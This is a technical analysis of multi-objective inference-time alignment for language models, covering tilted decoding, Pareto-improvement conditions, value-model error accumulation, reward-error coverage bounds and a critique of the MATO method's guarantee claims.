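λ min_k Gₖ(π) − KL(π ‖ π0)

Copying the reference model gives a gain of zero on every objective and no penalty, for a total of zero. The best policy π* does at least as well, so

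Gₖ(π*) ≥ KL(π* ‖ π0) / λ for every k

The KL divergence is positive whenever π* differs from π0. At each step, the decoder therefore either copies the reference model or strictly improves the expected final score on every objective, assuming that π0 generates the rest of the response.

The best policy under this weighting copies the reference model π0 only when no policy can improve every objective. If some policy could, we could follow it with a small probability ε and follow π0 otherwise. The gains would be proportional to ε, but the penalty for departing from π0 would only be of order ε². For small enough ε, the gains would exceed the penalty, so copying π0 would not be the best choice.

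Using advantages changes which weights the adversary picks, but not the tilt for given weights. In the example with three responses, the decoder now moves towards C, the only response whose lowest change is positive. The gain is small, so the tilt must be strong. If π0 gives A a probability of 98% and C 1%, λ has to exceed 92 before C becomes more likely than A.

When λ is small, this method recovers the minimum-norm weights. The advantages average zero under π0, so the function that the adversary minimizes is

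log Σ_z π0(z) exp(λ Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(z)) ≈ (λ²/2) w′Cw

and the minimum-norm weights are those that minimize w′Cw. At higher strengths the two methods diverge, as the Wi-Fi prefix shows:

| λ | Weight on helpfulness, smallest-gain method | Gain on each objective | Gains with minimum-norm weight 2/3: helpfulness, conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.658 | +0.05 | +0.05, +0.04 |
| 1 | 0.594 | +0.38 | +0.68, +0.04 |
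| 2 | 0.556 | +0.48 | +1.34, −0.40 |

At λ = 2, the minimum-norm weights lower conciseness. The smallest-gain method accounts for the actual strength λ, so its guarantee holds for any λ. Rescaling an objective changes how the gains are shared but can't turn a gain into a loss.

The guarantee applies to a policy that samples from the tilted distribution with exact advantages. If the decoder takes the top candidate instead, it picks "and" at all three strengths, and conciseness falls by 1.

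### Keeping objectives above a threshold

Maximizing the smallest gain is too cautious when one objective can't change. If every possible next token is equally safe, the smallest gain can't exceed zero. The decoder then copies π0, even if helpfulness could rise without making any other objective worse.

Requiring Gₖ ≥ 0 for every objective solves this. The policy can then maximize λ times a weighted sum of the gains, minus the KL penalty, under those constraints. The reference model satisfies them and gives this expression a value of zero, so the solution's weighted gain is at least KL/λ, and no objective falls below its level under the reference model. If all the weights are positive, the argument with ε shows that the decoder copies π0 only when no Pareto improvement exists at that step.

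The solution is again a tilt, with extra weight on any objective that would otherwise fall. At the Wi-Fi prefix with λ = 1, maximizing helpfulness alone raises it by 1.54 and lowers conciseness by 0.98. If conciseness is not allowed to fall, the solution gives it a weight of 0.58 and keeps the weight of 1 on helpfulness. Helpfulness then rises by 0.89 and conciseness stays the same.

SITAlign solves a very similar problem. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) bases the method on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people optimize one thing and accept good enough on the rest. At each token, SITAlign maximizes the expected score on one objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping each of the others above a threshold.

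The thresholds are fixed and don't depend on the reference model. For harmlessness, scored from −36 to 0, Chehade and colleagues chose −12 because GPT-4 judged over 90% of responses above that level to be harmless. A response's score could therefore fall from −3 to −12 and still meet the threshold. The method would become the constrained problem above if it used the reference model's action values and set each threshold to the reference model's value at the current prefix.

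Solving for the extra weights exactly at every token would be slow, so SITAlign computes them from a quadratic approximation. Chehade and colleagues bound the resulting loss in the Lagrangian, which combines the main objective and the constraints into a single number. A small loss in the Lagrangian doesn't show that each constraint holds. One of the bounds also contains the largest threshold as a separate term, so that bound need not shrink to zero as the approximation improves.

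In the experiments, the thresholds corresponded to a 50% win-tie rate against the baseline model on the constrained objective, with GPT-4 as the judge. SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's when the constraint was on harmlessness, and about 10% higher when it was on humor. MOD did better on the constrained objectives, so neither method dominates. A 50% win-tie rate also doesn't show that the constrained objective held steady. Because ties count as successes, the baseline model won half of the comparisons at that rate, and SITAlign won at most as many as it lost.

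Other methods constrain an average over prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* presents LARA, which subtracts a multiple of a harm score from the reward. Raising the multiple never increases the expected harm of the ideal tilted policy, so a binary search on a small set of prompts finds the multiple that meets the harm limit. If the limit were the reference model's own average harm, the exact solution would be at least as good as that model on both average reward and average safety. Responses to individual prompts could still get worse on either measure. The paper treats LARA as a heuristic when a decoder applies it token by token.

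In *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) combine max-min with thresholds, maximizing the lowest of several objectives while keeping others above set levels. They prove that the weights converge, up to an error that depends on the accuracy of the values, and they test the method on building temperature, simulated locomotion and traffic control. The same idea could protect every objective if each one appeared in both groups with its baseline score as the threshold, although the duplicates would break an assumption of the main convergence theorem. In the example with responses A, B and C, the model would write C six times out of seven and B once. Helpfulness would stay at 0.9, and safety would reach 0.29, higher than with C alone.

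For a single objective, a filter on next tokens can guarantee that a model does no worse than the reference model. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) removes every next token after which the probability of a safe response would be below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. If the safety probabilities are exact and some token always remains, the filtered model is at least as safe as the reference model on every prompt.

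Other objectives have no such guarantee, but Einbinder and colleagues limit how often the filter changes responses that would have been safe without it. If the original model is safe 90% of the time on every prompt and c is 0.5, the filter changes at most 11% of those responses. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces this limit to 3%, usually with a smaller gain in safety. Helpfulness can still fall in the responses that change.

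In practice, all these thresholds apply to predicted scores. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as producing a response that passes the learned safety threshold but violates the true constraint. Baseline-relative constraints have the same weakness. If the value model overestimates a policy's safety gain by 0.1, that policy can lower true safety by up to 0.1 and still satisfy the constraint.

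## From a single step to a whole response

A decoder can avoid lowering any objective's expected score at a single step, but users read whole responses. A 200-token response may take a dozen steps or two hundred, with different weights at each one. If no step lowers an objective's expected score, the whole response doesn't lower it either. The proof is mostly a matter of adding up the changes from each step.

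### Adding up the advantages

Split a response y into the blocks z₁, …, z_T that the decoder chose, and let hₜ be the prompt plus the text before step t. Adding block zₜ turns hₜ into hₜ₊₁, so the block's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

Aₖ(hₜ, zₜ) = Vₖ(hₜ₊₁) − Vₖ(hₜ)

When we add these changes over the whole response, the intermediate values cancel. The last value is the final score, because the response is complete, and the first is the reference model's expected score on the prompt. So

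Σₜ Aₖ(hₜ, zₜ) = rₖ(x, y) − Vₖ(x)

At the Wi-Fi prefix, for example, both values are 6. A response that continues with "and" gains 2 on helpfulness and loses 1 on conciseness. If the advantages of its later blocks add up to −0.5 and +0.4, its final scores are 7.5 and 5.4.

Averaging over all the responses that a policy π might write gives, for each prompt,

Jₖ(π) − Jₖ(π0) = E_π[Gₖ(h₁) + … + Gₖ(h_T)]

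where Gₖ(hₜ) is the expected gain at step t, the average advantage of the blocks that π might choose there. This is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for processes that run forever and count later rewards for less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) cites them as one of the first references for the lemma and describes versions with a fixed number of steps as ubiquitous.

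If every objective has a non-negative expected gain at every prefix that π can reach, then every term in the sum is at least zero, so Jₖ(π) ≥ Jₖ(π0) for every k. If some objective also has a positive expected gain at one of these prefixes, π is a Pareto improvement on the reference model for that prompt. This argument doesn't depend on the weights, so the decoder can change them at every step in any way that keeps the expected gains non-negative.

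Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) already used the same condition outside language modeling, in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*. They wanted to improve a known policy using only records of its past decisions, for example in treating sepsis with fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Their method maximizes the user's weighted sum of objectives, but requires a non-negative expected advantage on each objective in every state. It also limits changes to the policy where the records are sparse. They prove that, with high probability, no objective falls below the old policy's level by more than a set tolerance. The method solves a small optimization problem for every state. A language model has far too many prefixes for that, but a decoder only has to solve the problem at the prefixes it reaches.

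The lemma averages over the prefixes that the new policy reaches, and these prefixes may be rare under π0. This is a problem in training, where developers often judge a change on text from the old model. A decoder avoids the problem by checking the gains at its current prefix.

The guarantee applies to the average over possible responses. If a response continues with "and", its expected conciseness is 5 when π0 finishes it, and later steps keep the expected score from falling below 5, not below the original 6. Choosing the token at random is also necessary here, because each of the three tokens has a negative advantage on at least one objective.

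Decoders that draw a few candidates can meet the condition without averaging over every possible block. Picking one of 16 candidates uniformly at random is the same as sampling from π0, so the decoder meets the condition if its choice within each set does at least as well on every objective as the candidates' average. With two unrelated objectives, about a quarter of candidates are above average on both, so 16 draws will nearly always include one. With ten unrelated objectives, the chance that 16 draws include a candidate above average on all ten is under 2%. The decoder can usually still raise the expected score on all ten by choosing among several candidates with unequal probabilities, because the candidates' advantages rarely cancel exactly.

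### Letting later steps repay a loss

Requiring a non-negative gain at every step is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the reference model tends to write long answers once it has written a heading. A heading then lowers expected conciseness by, say, 0.5, so the per-step rule would forbid it. But the steered policy could follow the heading with unusually short paragraphs and gain 0.8, for a total of +0.3.

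A looser rule keeps a running total for each objective. The total starts at zero, and the decoder adds the expected gain Gₖ(hₜ) at each step, whether positive or negative. If the total is never negative at the end of a response, the expected score can't fall. The simplest way to ensure this is to allow a loss only when gains from earlier steps cover it. To allow the heading, the decoder has to let the total drop below zero. If the total can drop to −0.5, the rule guarantees only that the expected score falls by no more than 0.5. Later steps can make up the loss, but the decoder can't guarantee this in advance unless it has planned those steps.

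The budget must record expected gains, not gains that depend on which token is sampled. Suppose a decoder copies π0 at the Wi-Fi prefix and then lets conciseness fall back to 6 whenever the sampled token has raised it above 6. After a full stop, the decoder gives up the 2 points it gained by chance. After "and" or "because", conciseness stays at 5 or 3. The average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 5, so conciseness has dropped by one point even though the decoder never chose to lower it below 6.

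Kakade and Langford also show how gains on some prefixes can make up for losses on others. At each step, their method follows the new policy with a small probability α and the old one otherwise. If the new policy's advantage is positive on average over the states that the old policy visits, a small enough α guarantees an improvement. The same idea works for several objectives if the average advantage is positive for each and α is small enough for all of them. But the guaranteed gain is tiny, only 0.00125 in their normalized units when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the average advantage is 0.1.

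### Values must look ahead

The values in these proofs predict the final score. A score for the text so far can point in the opposite direction.

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest, and the decoder is considering two opening sentences. One is "You can do this tonight with things from your garage", which π0 follows with advice to use petrol 60% of the time and soapy water 40% of the time. The other is "Wasp stings can kill people with allergies", which usually leads to advice to call a professional. If π0 chooses each opening half the time, made-up safety scores could look like this:

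| Opening | Safety of the text so far | Apparent advantage | Expected final safety | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things from your garage | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Stings can kill | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

A decoder that scores only the text so far would favor the first opening and measure a gain in safety. A later step could steer away from petrol, but the opening has already made that advice likely.

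The changes in a look-back score over a response add up to the final score minus the score of an empty response. A rule that never lets the score fall therefore guarantees only that the final score is at least as high as an empty response's, when the correct baseline is the reference model's average. This matters for MATO, which sets its weights using surrogate rewards for the text already written.

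A value that is one step late can be useless for choosing the next token. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which the model writes a string of zeros and ones, each equally likely, and the reward is the share of ones. At the tilt strength they use, the ideal tilted model would write a one about 73% of the time. If the decoder uses the value of the previous prefix, every next token gets the same score, so the decoder copies the reference model and writes ones half the time. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that a late value can still show that the previous token was a mistake. Their algorithm, VGB, uses this information by sometimes deleting text and trying again.

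### How errors in the values add up

Suppose each estimated action value is within ε of the true one. The expected gain is the average action value under π minus the average under π0, and the estimate of each average can be off by up to ε. A step is therefore certain to be safe only if its estimated gain exceeds 2ε. If the decoder accepts any step with a non-negative estimated gain, it can lose up to 2ε per step, or 2εT over T steps.

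For example, 200 tokens in blocks of 16 take 13 steps. With ε = 0.02, the possible loss is 2 × 0.02 × 13 = 0.52, more than half of a scale from 0 to 1. Kakade and Langford quote a similar bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) for processes that discount each later reward by a factor γ, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps.

If π moves only a share δ of the probability from some blocks to others, the bound on the error in the estimated gain shrinks to 2εδ. At the Wi-Fi prefix with λ = 1, maximizing the smallest gain moves 19% of the probability and raises both objectives by 0.38. That step is safe as long as each action value is off by less than about 1 point. A weaker tilt wouldn't be much safer, because the gain shrinks along with the possible error.

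The decoder can also prevent much of the build-up by requiring the average prediction after the next block to be no lower than its prediction for the current prefix. The predictions then cancel between steps, just as the true values did, leaving only the errors in the first and last predictions. If every step meets this requirement, the total loss is at most 2ε, or 0.04 in the example, however long the response is.

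But a value model's predictions can contradict each other. It might predict 0.62 for a prefix but an average of only 0.58 after the next block under π0, in which case even copying the reference model fails the test. The decoder can copy it anyway and restart the comparison, but each restart can add another 2ε to the loss. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a related result, that errors in sampling from a tilted distribution don't grow with length if the estimates are the exact values for some other reward.

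Without such consistency, small errors can add up to large effects. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the tokens a, b and c are equally likely, and a response is acceptable if it contains no c. The correct decoder would write a and b equally often. If the value model overestimates every prefix that ends in a by 10%, the decoder writes a about 52.4% of the time. In 400 tokens, that is about 10 extra a's, one standard deviation above the correct average. In 10,000 tokens, it is about 238 extra, almost five standard deviations. Every response still satisfies the rule against c, but the average score falls on any objective that rewards b more than a. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB avoids this growth for a broad class of errors, though their theorems cover one tilted distribution, not the separate scores of several objectives.

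### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks mean fewer steps and fewer chances for errors to accumulate. They also make the differences between candidates easier to detect. Under π0, the variance of the final score equals the sum of the average squared advantages over all the steps. If the final score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the typical advantage is therefore about 0.2/√T:

| Tokens per block | Steps for 200 tokens | Possible loss at ε = 0.02 | Typical advantage |
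|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 8.00 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.52 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.200 |

The typical advantage of a single token is smaller than the error. Part of the difficulty is the training data. Son and colleagues trained RMOD's value models on 4 responses per prompt for two of their datasets and 16 for the third. All prefixes of a response have the same target, the response's final score, so the effect of any one token is hard to isolate.

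But longer blocks give the decoder fewer chances to steer the response. With perfect values and a constant spread of scores, choosing among 16 candidates at each of 13 steps could gain about 3.6 times as much as choosing once among 16 complete responses. Matching that gain with a single choice might require an enormous number of complete responses.

Son and colleagues found signs of both effects. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the win rates of all the decoding methods fell as blocks grew from 16 to 64 and 256 tokens. On UltraFeedback, they tried blocks of 4 to 128 tokens, and the worst reward improved most at 16 and 32. Son and colleagues suggest that value models distinguish poorly between very short blocks. Blocks of 16 or 32 tokens therefore seem a reasonable starting point, but the best length depends on the value model's accuracy, which developers can measure by comparing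 its predictions with the final scores of held-out responses.

### When the scores misjudge what people want

Even perfect values predict only the scores rₖ, which may differ from people's own judgment. Let uₖ be the score that people's judgment would give, and let the reward error ηₖ be the typical (root-mean-square) gap between rₖ and uₖ on responses from π0. Even when ηₖ is small, the gap can be large on the responses the decoder selects. Selection tends to make the gap larger, because a response can rank highly by being overrated as well as by being good.

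How much worse depends on coverage, which measures how far the selected responses lie from what the reference model usually writes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

κ = E_π[π(y | x) / π0(y | x)]

On average, π makes its own responses κ times more probable than π0 does. κ equals 1 if the two policies are the same and grows when π concentrates on responses that are rare under π0. A high κ means the reference model covers the policy's responses poorly.

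The measured gain minus the true gain is the average under π0 of (π/π0 − 1)(rₖ − uₖ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

ηₖ √(κ − 1)

Huang and colleagues use a very similar inequality. Suppose the reward error is 0.05 and the program keeps the best of 16 complete responses. If there are no ties, κ is 16²/31, or about 8.3, and the true gain could be 0.13 below the measured one. If the program instead chooses the best of 16 at each of 13 blocks, the coefficients multiply to a κ of about 800 billion, which makes the bound useless. Gentler steering keeps the bound useful over more steps. The smallest-gain tilt at the Wi-Fi prefix has a κ of 1.29, and after 13 steps like it, κ would be 27 and the true gain could be 0.26 below the measured one.

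Rohatgi and colleagues note the same multiplication in a different setting, where the probability of a whole response can double with every step even if no step more than doubles a token's probability. These bounds describe the worst case, in which the reward errors fall where selection makes them most harmful. RMOD's responses may still be good, but accurate rewards on ordinary responses don't guarantee that.

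### What theory proves about imperfect scores

Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method that uses only an imperfect score, there is a case in which it falls short of a better policy by at least a quarter of η√κ, where κ is the better policy's coverage coefficient. More computation can't remove this limit, because the samples and scores don't contain enough information.

Best-of-N sampling, which draws N complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score, doesn't always reach the limit. The bound on its shortfall has one term that shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other term, η√N, grows because more draws also include more overrated responses. Even with the ideal N, the shortfall can be proportional to η^(2/3) instead of η. For η = 0.01, that is 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. In one experiment on school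 mathematics, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the score kept rising.

Huang and colleagues' alternative weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives no weight to responses below it. A KL tilt weights responses exponentially, so it can promote a rare, overrated response far more than their method does. They prove that their method reaches the best possible rate when its regularization is well chosen, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. They also note that a KL tilt can miss this rate at every strength. If the policy to match is the reference model, κ is 1, and their theorem limits the loss relative to that model to a constant times η. For a single objective, this guarantees doing no worse than the reference model, up to the reward error.

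In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (March 2026) argue that best-of-N looks worse in that analysis than it does in practice. They replace the expected score with the win rate against the reference model, and measure reward error by how often the reward model misjudges which of two responses is better. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They explain that rare responses with very large errors can ruin an average score but barely affect a win rate.

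Large values of N still cause over-optimization. Sriraman and Block avoid it by picking at random from the top 1/M of the candidates. With M = 10 and 1,000 candidates, for example, the program picks one of the best 100. Drawing more candidates makes the cutoff more accurate without making the selection more extreme. The possible shortfall has three parts: M times the pairwise error, 1/N, and the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds M times the reference model's.

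Their result doesn't guarantee anything about expected scores, and they prove that a small pairwise error isn't enough for such a guarantee. Suppose a new policy wins 90% of comparisons by 0.1 points and loses the rest by 2 points. Its average score is 0.11 points lower despite the high win rate. Which measure is right depends on how much a rare bad response matters, and for safety it may matter a great deal.

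People's combined preferences may not fit any score. If three equal groups rank responses A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, September 2026) therefore uses a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer, rather than a score. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. One of its two methods draws N responses, compares every pair, and solves the resulting game for the probability of returning each response.

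The distance from equilibrium is provably at most three times the preference error multiplied by the universal coverage coefficient, which is the largest κ that any policy could have. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. By contrast, the rate from Huang and colleagues grows only with the square root of κ and needs good coverage of a single better policy. Without a common score, any response might be the one that beats the chosen policy, so the reference model has to cover all of them.

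This bound is too weak to guarantee anything for language models. The universal coefficient is 1 divided by the probability of the least likely response, so it is at least as large as the number of possible responses. With a preference error of 0.02, the bound is below its trivial maximum of 1 only if the coefficient is under 17, and a language model can write vastly more responses than that. In experiments with 64 candidates, the method's win rate against the datasets' reference answers still rose from 62.9% to 73.5% on summaries and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each test used 100 prompts and a language model as the judge.

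An exact equilibrium policy would win at least half of its comparisons with the reference model. But these comparisons measure one overall preference, so the policy could still be less safe than the reference model if people liked its other qualities enough.

### From K scores to K preferences

With several objectives, κ is the same for all of them, but each has its own reward error, which can make a true loss look like a gain. Suppose the reward errors for helpfulness and conciseness are both 0.05, so each measured gain could be wrong by up to 0.1. A measured gain of 0.20 on helpfulness is still a true gain, but a measured gain of 0.05 on conciseness could be a true loss of 0.05, so the decoder can improve both scores without improving both preferences.

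Methods that only keep a score at the reference model's level have no margin for such errors. Steering harder towards helpfulness also raises κ, which weakens the safety guarantee even if the measured safety score doesn't change. Each protected objective therefore needs a margin above the reference level, and the objective with the least reliable reward model needs the largest one.

Developers can estimate ηₖ by asking people to rate a sample of the reference model's responses. If the decoder computes its probabilities exactly, they can also estimate κ by averaging π/π0 over steered responses, though a few extreme responses can dominate that average.

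Together, the following six conditions are sufficient to guarantee a Pareto improvement on a given prompt. The first four ensure that no expected score falls, the fifth makes the change a Pareto improvement in the scores, and the sixth extends that improvement to the preferences the scores are meant to measure.

1. The baseline is the reference model with ordinary sampling, and the K scores are fixed in advance.
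2. For each objective, the decoder estimates the expected final score if π0 finishes the response. Every action value it uses is within a known error εₖ of the true one.
3. At every prefix it can reach, the decoder either copies π0 or moves a share δ of the probability in a way that gives every objective an estimated gain of at least 2εₖδ.
4. The decoder draws the next block from the same distribution for which it calculated those gains.
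5. At some prefix that the decoder has a chance of reaching, at least one objective's estimated gain is above that minimum.
6. Over the whole response, every expected score rises by at least ηₖ√(κ − 1), and at least one rises by more.

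## Reweighting from the text already written: the MATO method

MATO resets the weights at every token according to the text written so far. Luo and colleagues released it in May 2026 and later revised the paper. The method needs no training and no reward models, so it works for any preference that a user can put into words. The revised paper describes the reweighting as "ensuring Pareto-improving alignment during generation". The proposition about the weights doesn't show this, and most of the experiments report averages that can rise even when the score on one objective falls.

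### Scores from a pair of prompts

MATO builds on OPAD, a method for following one instruction more closely. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, run the same language model twice at each step, once with a principle c in the prompt and once without it. A principle might tell the model to behave like an experienced researcher. If the principle makes a token more probable, OPAD raises that token's probability further:

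π_OPAD(z) ∝ π(z | c) × (π(z | c) / π0(z))^(1/β)

Here π(z | c) is the token's probability with the principle in the prompt. The published score also includes the ratio for the previous token, but that ratio is the same for every candidate, so normalization removes it. A smaller β exaggerates the principle more, and too much exaggeration makes the responses worse. On a set of personalized tasks, OPAD won 55.5% of its comparisons and lost 7.3% at β = 2, but at β = 0.5 it won 39.0% and lost 48.8%. Zhu and colleagues also warn that strict adherence can make responses formulaic.

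When a prompt contains several preferences, a single ratio can't show which of them the response neglects. MATO therefore uses a separate prompt for each preference. The surrogate reward of a token is

R̂ₖ(z) = β log(π(z | cₖ) / π0(z))

where cₖ describes preference k. For example, if "use concise language" raises the probability of a full stop from 50% to 70%, then with β = 1 the full stop has a surrogate reward of log(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 for conciseness.

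This formula recovers the score used to train a perfectly tuned model, up to a constant. MATO replaces the tuned model with a prompted one, which is a big assumption. Tuning moves probability towards text with a high score, while a prompt moves it towards whatever the model tends to write after that instruction. The surrogate reward therefore measures how strongly the text suggests that the instruction was in the prompt.

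Text can suggest this without satisfying the preference. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants a vivid sentence containing the words bench, kid, line, ride and sit. OPAD, which uses the same kind of ratio, listed the words in a row and called the result "a vivid description that paints a clear picture". The judge gave it 2 out of 5 for style.

Conversely, the surrogate reward can stay near zero even when the response fully satisfies the preference. For example, a competent model avoids serious grammatical errors whether or not the prompt asks it to, so the two probabilities are almost equal.

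### The weight rule

Let Sₖ be the running sum of objective k's surrogate rewards over the tokens written so far. MATO sets the weights to

wₖ = wₖ⁰ exp(−Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ wⱼ⁰ exp(−Sⱼ/τ)

where wₖ⁰ is the user's initial weight. Objectives with low sums gain weight. A high τ keeps the weights close to the user's, and a low τ moves them quickly. Luo and colleagues use τ = 1.

Suppose the initial weights are equal and the sums are 3 and 1. The exponentials of the negated sums are 0.050 and 0.368, so the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. If a constant offset unrelated to the preference made the first sum 2 points too high, the true sums are both 1 and the weights should have stayed equal.

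Such offsets are expected because the surrogate reward leaves out the constant β log Zₖ, which differs between objectives. The constant doesn't matter when the program compares tokens on one objective, but it does matter in the weight rule, which compares objectives. In the Wi-Fi example, with perfectly tuned models, β = 1 and the three continuations treated as complete responses, a sum of zero corresponds to a score of 6.82 for helpfulness and 7.33 for conciseness. Prompted models add other offsets. If one instruction barely changes the model's wording and another changes it a lot, the sums might reach 0 and 5, which would give the first objective 99% of the weight. Most of that weight would have little effect, because the first prompt hardly changes the probabilities.

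The rule can also override the user's priorities. With initial weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the same sums of 3 and 1, the new weights are 0.35 and 0.65, so the objective that the user cared about less has more influence. The weights become equal when the first objective's sum exceeds the second's by τ log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This threshold doesn't grow with the length of the response, although the sums can.

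### From the weights to the next token

MATO combines the K single-preference distributions using these weights. It then multiplies the result by an anchor, the model's distribution when a single prompt C lists all the preferences and the user's initial weights:

π′(z) ∝ π(z | C) × ∏ₖ π(z | cₖ)^wₖ

The anchor prompt stays the same throughout the response, which helps to keep the text coherent.

Next, MATO updates this distribution 80 times before drawing a token. Each update favors tokens that are already more probable than under π0, and penalizes moving away from π′ and from the previous update. The update formula comes from *Amulet*, a method that treats every token as a separate online learning problem.

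The 80 updates turn out to be equivalent to one multiplication. (This calculation is new here.) Each update only adds and rescales log-probabilities, so the result always has the form

π_final(z) ∝ π0(z) × (π′(z) / π0(z))^m

With the published settings, m is 1 at the start, 1.81 after 10 updates and 1.93 after 80, and never goes above 2. A decoder could apply the power of 1.93 directly and skip the updates. Luo and colleagues found that 80 updates worked best and suggest that too many may distort the direction of optimization. But if the code follows the published formula, the direction can't change, and going from 80 to 100 updates only raises m from 1.93 to 1.94.

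The same calculation allows a comparison with simpler methods. Define a prompt's effect on a token as the logarithm of its probability with the prompt divided by its probability under π0. Each method then raises π0 to some power and adds multiples of the prompts' effects:

| Method | Power of π0 | Multiplier, combined prompt | Multiplier, weighted single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All preferences in the prompt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
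| OPAD, β = 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MATO before the updates | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MATO after 80 updates | 2.93 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Raising π0 to the power of 2.93 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.34, which favors tokens that are already likely. This happens even if the prompts have no effect. In that case, the probabilities at the Wi-Fi prefix would change from 50%, 25% and 25% to about 79%, 10% and 10%. Expected conciseness would rise from 6 to 7.2, and expected helpfulness would fall from 6 to 5.4. MATO can therefore lower an objective before any reweighting. Part of its measured gain could also come from the lower temperature. Sampling the baselines at the same temperature would show whether it does.

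### What Proposition 4.1 proves

Luo and colleagues start from the max-min game and apply it to the running sums:

max_π min_w Σₖ wₖ Sₖ

At a fixed prefix, each Sₖ is already a known number. No choice of next token can change it, so the policy has nothing to maximize. Only the choice of weights remains, and Proposition 4.1 solves that problem with an added penalty:

min_w Σₖ wₖ Sₖ + τ KL(w ‖ w⁰)

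The proof is correct. It repeats the derivation of the tilt, with weights in place of token probabilities and a minus sign because low sums gain weight. It yields the weight rule above and shows that no other weights do as well on this problem. But the problem contains no expected score, baseline or next-token distribution, so its solution can't show that the next token improves anything.

The weights can be wrong for the next token even if every other part of the method is exact. Suppose the sums at the Wi-Fi prefix are 3 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. Using true action values and λ = 1, a tilt with these weights raises conciseness by 1.82 but lowers helpfulness by 0.85. To raise both, the weight on helpfulness must be between 0.5 and about 0.67. That range depends on which tokens can come next, and the running sums don't contain this information.

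RMOD, by contrast, bases its weights on the predicted final scores of candidate blocks. MATO's formula is faster because it leaves these predictions out.

Under a much stronger assumption, the sums could support a guarantee. If every prompted model were a perfectly tuned model, the final score would be

rₖ(x, y) = Sₖ + β log Zₖ

The constant β log Zₖ is never below the reference model's average score, because the exponential inside Zₖ weights high scores more heavily. Any response whose sums all ended at zero or above would therefore score at least the reference average on every objective. This argument is also new here. But MATO doesn't require the sums to end above zero, and nobody has shown that prompts behave like perfect tuning.

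The six conditions for a guarantee on a whole response give a fuller test:

| Condition | MATO |
|---|---|
| Fixed baseline and scores | No stated baseline for the Pareto claim; decoding uses surrogate rewards, but the evaluation uses judges |
| Action values with known errors | Surrogate rewards with unknown errors |
| A safe estimated gain, or a copy of π0, at every prefix | No estimate of expected gains, so no way to reject a harmful step |
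| Sampling from the distribution behind those estimates | Sampling from the updated distribution, with no estimates to match it |
| A clear gain on at least one objective | No check |
| A margin for errors in the scores | No margin |

MATO fails the second, third and sixth conditions, and the fourth and fifth are meaningless without estimated gains. It could easily meet the first by naming a baseline. Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, MATO may still produce Pareto improvements on many prompts, but it can't guarantee them.

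The revised paper describes the surrogate rewards more carefully than the earlier version. In one example, the sums for informativeness and conciseness both rise throughout the response. The earlier version concludes that the model can "discover and optimize for both preferences simultaneously", while the revision says only that it "increases both surrogate signals simultaneously". The revised wording is better because a sum that keeps rising as the text gets longer is not a direct measure of conciseness.

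Luo and colleagues also revised the limitations section. In the earlier version, they warn that a weak model may produce poor rewards. In the revision, they add that they validated the surrogate rewards only against language-model judges, and that this doesn't establish token-level calibration or agreement with people. They did not similarly qualify the word "ensuring", even though that claim requires calibrated scores and other conditions.

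### The likeness to exponential weights

MATO's weight rule has the same form as exponential weights, also called Hedge, a standard algorithm for repeated decisions. In each round, the algorithm spreads its weight over K options, and then each option receives a loss. An option's next weight is its initial weight times exp(−total loss/τ), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. In MATO, the options are the objectives and the losses are their surrogate rewards.

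Hedge has a well-known guarantee. Suppose the initial weights are equal and the options' costs never differ by more than B in one round. After N rounds,

total weighted cost ≤ lowest total cost of any option + τ log K + N B²/(8τ)

The last two terms give an upper limit on the regret, which is how much worse the algorithm did than the best single option. With a good choice of τ, this limit grows only as the square root of N, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

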